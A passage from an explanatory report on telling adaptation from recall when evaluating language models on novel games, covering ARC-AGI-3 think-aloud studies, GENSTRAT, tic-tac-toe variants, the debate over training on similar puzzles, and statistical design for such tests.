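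These rates are less informative than they look because they come only from completed games, and a player who never corrects an important mistake is unlikely to finish. The totals also aren't comparable between people and models, because models write down their beliefs as explicit claims, while people often leave them vague or unspoken. Liu and colleagues found loose descriptions, which leave out details such as timing, in 50% of the human runs and 14% of the models' runs.

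A player can also arrive at the right belief by elimination. Suppose a model guesses that a game is Breakout, then Sokoban, then peg solitaire, and the third guess fits. It has used feedback to choose among games it already knew, which is a weaker kind of adaptation than working out a rule that none of them has. Evaluators can see the difference by asking for a prediction before each action. In the game SC25, for example, one participant guessed that a yellow pattern caused teleportation, drew the pattern and checked where the character ended up. When the character later arrived somewhere unexpected, the participant ran more tests and proposed that the character's size mattered. A player is unlikely to find a rule that specific by going through familiar games.

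Some models build such checks themselves. ARC Prize reports that in the maze game tu93, GPT-6 Astra had a workspace for running code and wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

The new belief also has to last. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run of ar25 in which Opus 4.7 correctly understood mirrored movement on the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move. An evaluator who stopped reading there would have recorded a successful revision, but the model then came to believe in rules about punching holes that the game did not have.

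Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, running in the standard harness, later lost or distorted 55 of the 221 mechanisms it had understood. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning, it lost or distorted only 4 of 132. Better memory is the likely reason, but the adapter hides most of that reasoning, so the researchers may have missed some lapses. They found written evidence of understanding for 41% of the mechanisms with the adapter and 78% without it, even though the model finished all 25 games with the adapter and only 12 without.

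### Strategy that changes with the opponent or the rules

A player who adapts should change its play when the best play changes. But language models also change their play in response to irrelevant details, such as the order of the actions in the prompt, so an evaluator needs a control like the rescaled payoffs, which should not affect play. The change also has to be in the right direction. In the ultimatum game with 40 points for rejecting, a rise in rejections of offers below 40 could be evidence of adaptation, but a rise in rejections of all offers would not be.

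Doing well against a new opponent is even weaker evidence of adaptation, because a strong player does well against most opponents without adjusting to any of them. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against programs with fixed strategies and compared the results with the models' tournament ratings. When the models could read a program's strategy, each extra chip of rating was associated with 1.10 extra chips per deal. When the strategy was hidden, the figure was 0.92, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.58. General skill seems to carry over roughly in full to play against a hidden strategy, without the model needing to learn anything about the opponent.

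The models' reasoning traces from the tournament fit this interpretation. More reasoning about hidden cards or later moves was associated with larger winnings in the games that called for it, but more reasoning about the opponent was not. Single deals gave the models little chance to learn about an opponent. In a longer series, the program could switch strategy partway through, and the evaluator could count how many deals the model needs to respond.

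### Good moves in an unseen game

Low regret from the first move can come from working through the rules, from transfer, or from easy decisions, but not from feedback. In the easiest third of GENSTRAT's 50 games, even the weakest models chose a zero-regret action in 89% of the decisions that Shadarevian and colleagues could score. In the hardest third the share was still 69%, but that figure comes from only two of the 16 games. Counting only decisions in which the actions differ in value, as Rada and Lisý did for tic-tac-toe, removes some of the easy ones.

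In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to judge 121 grid games from the rules alone, without playing them. The games are variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them never published before. One has a 10×10 board and requires seven in a row, while another gives the first player two pieces on the opening move. People and models judged how likely the first player was to win, how likely a draw was, and how much fun the game would be. About 20 people judged each game on each question, and each model answered 20 times.

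For 78 of the games, the researchers could calculate or closely estimate the result of perfect play, on a scale from −1 (the first player loses) to 1 (the first player wins). The table shows how well the predictions matched these results. R² is the share of the variation between games that the predictions account for, and a prediction counts as accurate if it is within 0.5 of the true result.

| Judge | R² | Accurate (%) |
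|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 | 60 |
| Random play | 0.39 | 57 |
| People | 0.62 | 69 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88 |
| Search program | 0.89 | 91 |

GPT-4's training data certainly included text about tic-tac-toe, but general impressions of such games were not enough for it to predict results well. When it answered without reasoning first, its predictions fitted the true results worse than those from random play.

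In one game, GPT-5's prediction reversed with more reasoning. The board is 5×5 and three in a row wins, but the first player can win only on a diagonal. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5's average prediction was −0.63, meaning that the second player would probably win. The average rose to −0.21 at medium effort and 1.00 at high effort.

The last answer is correct. The first player takes the centre, which lies on both long diagonals. The second player's reply can block at most one of them, so the first player takes a square next to the centre on an open diagonal. That makes two in a row with a free square at each end. The second player can block only one end and has just two pieces on the board, so the first player wins on the third move.

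The rule looks like a handicap, which may be why the low-effort answer favoured the second player. A stored answer would probably have been available at low effort too, so this is good evidence that GPT-5 worked out the result from the rules. But extra time can also help a model retrieve a stored answer, and the researchers chose this game because the answers differed so much. An evaluator could compare low-effort and high-effort answers on every game in a test.

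### Naming the wrong game

A model that calls a new game by an old game's name seems to have no stored solution to the new one, but it hasn't necessarily failed to adapt, since people do the same. Liu and colleagues found comparisons with something outside the game in 26% of the human runs and 22% of the models' completed runs. One participant thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when nothing happened.

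Likening a new game to a familiar one can even help a model play it. One model compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another compared ft09 to Lights Out, a puzzle about switching off a grid of lights. Neither model had identified its game correctly, but what it knew about the familiar game was still useful, and both models finished.

Adaptation differs from recall in whether the player stops acting on a comparison with a familiar game once the evidence turns against it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5's mistaken remark about ls20, which begins "it could be more like 'Breakout'". The remark was only a guess, and it became a problem when the model went on to play by it.

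Comparisons are also so common that an evaluator can't treat each one as a failure. Collins and colleagues used o3 to label the reasoning traces of three models predicting who would win. Between 77% and 83% of the traces compared the game to another one, while only 15% to 44% played out any moves. The knowledge behind a comparison can be unreliable. DeepSeek R1 recalled in one trace that perfect play in Gomoku, or five in a row, often leads to a draw, and in another that the first player wins.

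Recognising a rule very early points to memory only if nothing the player had already seen could have suggested it. In the think-aloud study, models understood between 6% and 13% of mechanisms before those mechanisms first took effect, depending on the model and harness, compared with 4% for people. But a player can often guess a rule from the opening screen or an earlier level. For example, a person in tu93 identified the green square as the goal nine actions before reaching it.

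### Is practice on similar games cheating?

Evaluators disagree about whether a model is adapting or recalling when it has never seen the test games but has trained on thousands like them. The argument goes back to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with much more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but Chollet still described the result as a new ability to adapt to novel tasks, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argued that such training had turned the benchmark into a test of memorized rules. It attributed most of the score to the training, but this was a guess, because ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training.

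By 2026 ARC Prize was itself arguing, largely as the critics had, that after practice on enough generated puzzles, a model has little left to work out in a new one. Its score then reflects the effort put into preparing it and gives no reason to expect similar results on another kind of problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found shallow generalization after training on near-copies, which supports this argument. People don't need such preparation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

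Training on similar games can be defended because people also bring experience to a new game. The person who thought of Mario pipes had years of practice with other people's video games, and no one disqualifies human players for that. Learning to adapt also takes practice. AdA trained on billions of XLand tasks, yet it still had to use its early trials at a new task to find out what was hidden. Practice on similar tasks also doesn't guarantee success. The winners of the 2025 ARC competition used synthetic puzzles and further training during the test, and their model reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. But the model had only 4 billion parameters, so a larger one might have gained more.

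The two sides are partly defending different claims. If chance decides a game's hidden rule after training, practice on similar games can't reveal that rule, so a player that improves on its second attempt has adapted. Practice does, however, make it unfair to compare the player with people who are seeing the format for the first time, as ARC-AGI-3's action count does, because a practised player has less to explore.

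Practice on one kind of game also limits what anyone can infer from the score about other genres. A company that wants a model for one kind of task may not mind, since it is paying for that practice. Someone who wants to know how the model handles unfamiliar tasks should discount the score unless the model does about as well on games from other designers.

### Counting games instead of matches

Evaluators often play many matches of a few games. This measures those games precisely but gives little information about others. Suppose a model's true win rate varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.25, around an average of 0.5. If the evaluator draws $G$ games at random and plays $m$ matches of each, the standard error of the average win rate is

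$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2}{G} + \frac{0.1875}{Gm}}$$

The first term comes from the choice of games. The second comes from luck within matches, and 0.1875 is the average variance of a single win-or-lose match under these assumptions. Playing more matches shrinks only the second term.

| Games | Matches per game | Total matches | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.057 |
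| 20 | No limit | No limit | 0.056 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.035 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.020 |

Playing 200 games once each takes a tenth as many matches as playing 20 games 100 times each, and gives a better estimate. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 matches across the 20 games as independent would report a standard error of 0.011, about five times too small.

A standard deviation of 0.25 is not extreme. Verma and colleagues give an interval of ±6 points for o1 on gg-bench, which is far too wide to come from treating the 3,780 matches as independent. If they calculated it across the 126 games, the standard deviation is about 0.34.

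The intervals in GENSTRAT's main ranking account for the luck of the cards but not the choice of the 50 games, because Shadarevian and colleagues calculated them by resampling pairs of deals. That choice matters for individual models. When Llama, the weakest model, is left out, the variance in how models fared from game to game was about two-thirds of the variance in their overall strength. The order of the models is steadier. Rankings from random sets of 12 games had a median correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking.

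A test for adaptation could put these points together as follows:

1. Fix the version of the model, then draw 50 games from a generator with a secret seed. Give each game a hidden rule with two equally likely settings that call for different moves.
2. Run a recognition test on each game, and record any old game that the model names.
3. Let the model play two attempts in a row with the same setting, keeping its memory between them. Repeat this ten times per game, starting each time with an empty memory and a new draw.
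4. Do the same with the setting redrawn between the two attempts. Use an identical prompt that doesn't reveal whether the setting will change.
5. For each game, subtract the average improvement in step 4 from the average improvement in step 3. This leaves one number per game.
6. Repeat the test on a smaller set of hand-made games from designers who had no part in the generator, and report the two sets separately.

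In an invented example, the win rate rises from 0.50 to 0.80 when the setting stays the same and from 0.50 to 0.55 when it changes. The difference between the two gains is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If this difference varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.25, including the luck within matches, the standard error is 0.25/√50, or about 0.035, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.32. The model has adapted to the hidden rules, and practice with the controls accounts for only a small part of its improvement. A first-attempt win rate well above 0.50 would mean that the game or the harness was revealing the setting.

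With 20 games, the same test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.16. The evaluator would need about 50 games to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.10.

These figures hold only if the games are independent draws, and games with the same parent are not. Suppose the 50 games come from ten parents, five from each, and results for games with the same parent have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the 50 games give about as much precision as 17 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.061. The evaluator would then learn more by adding parents than by deriving more games from the same ten.
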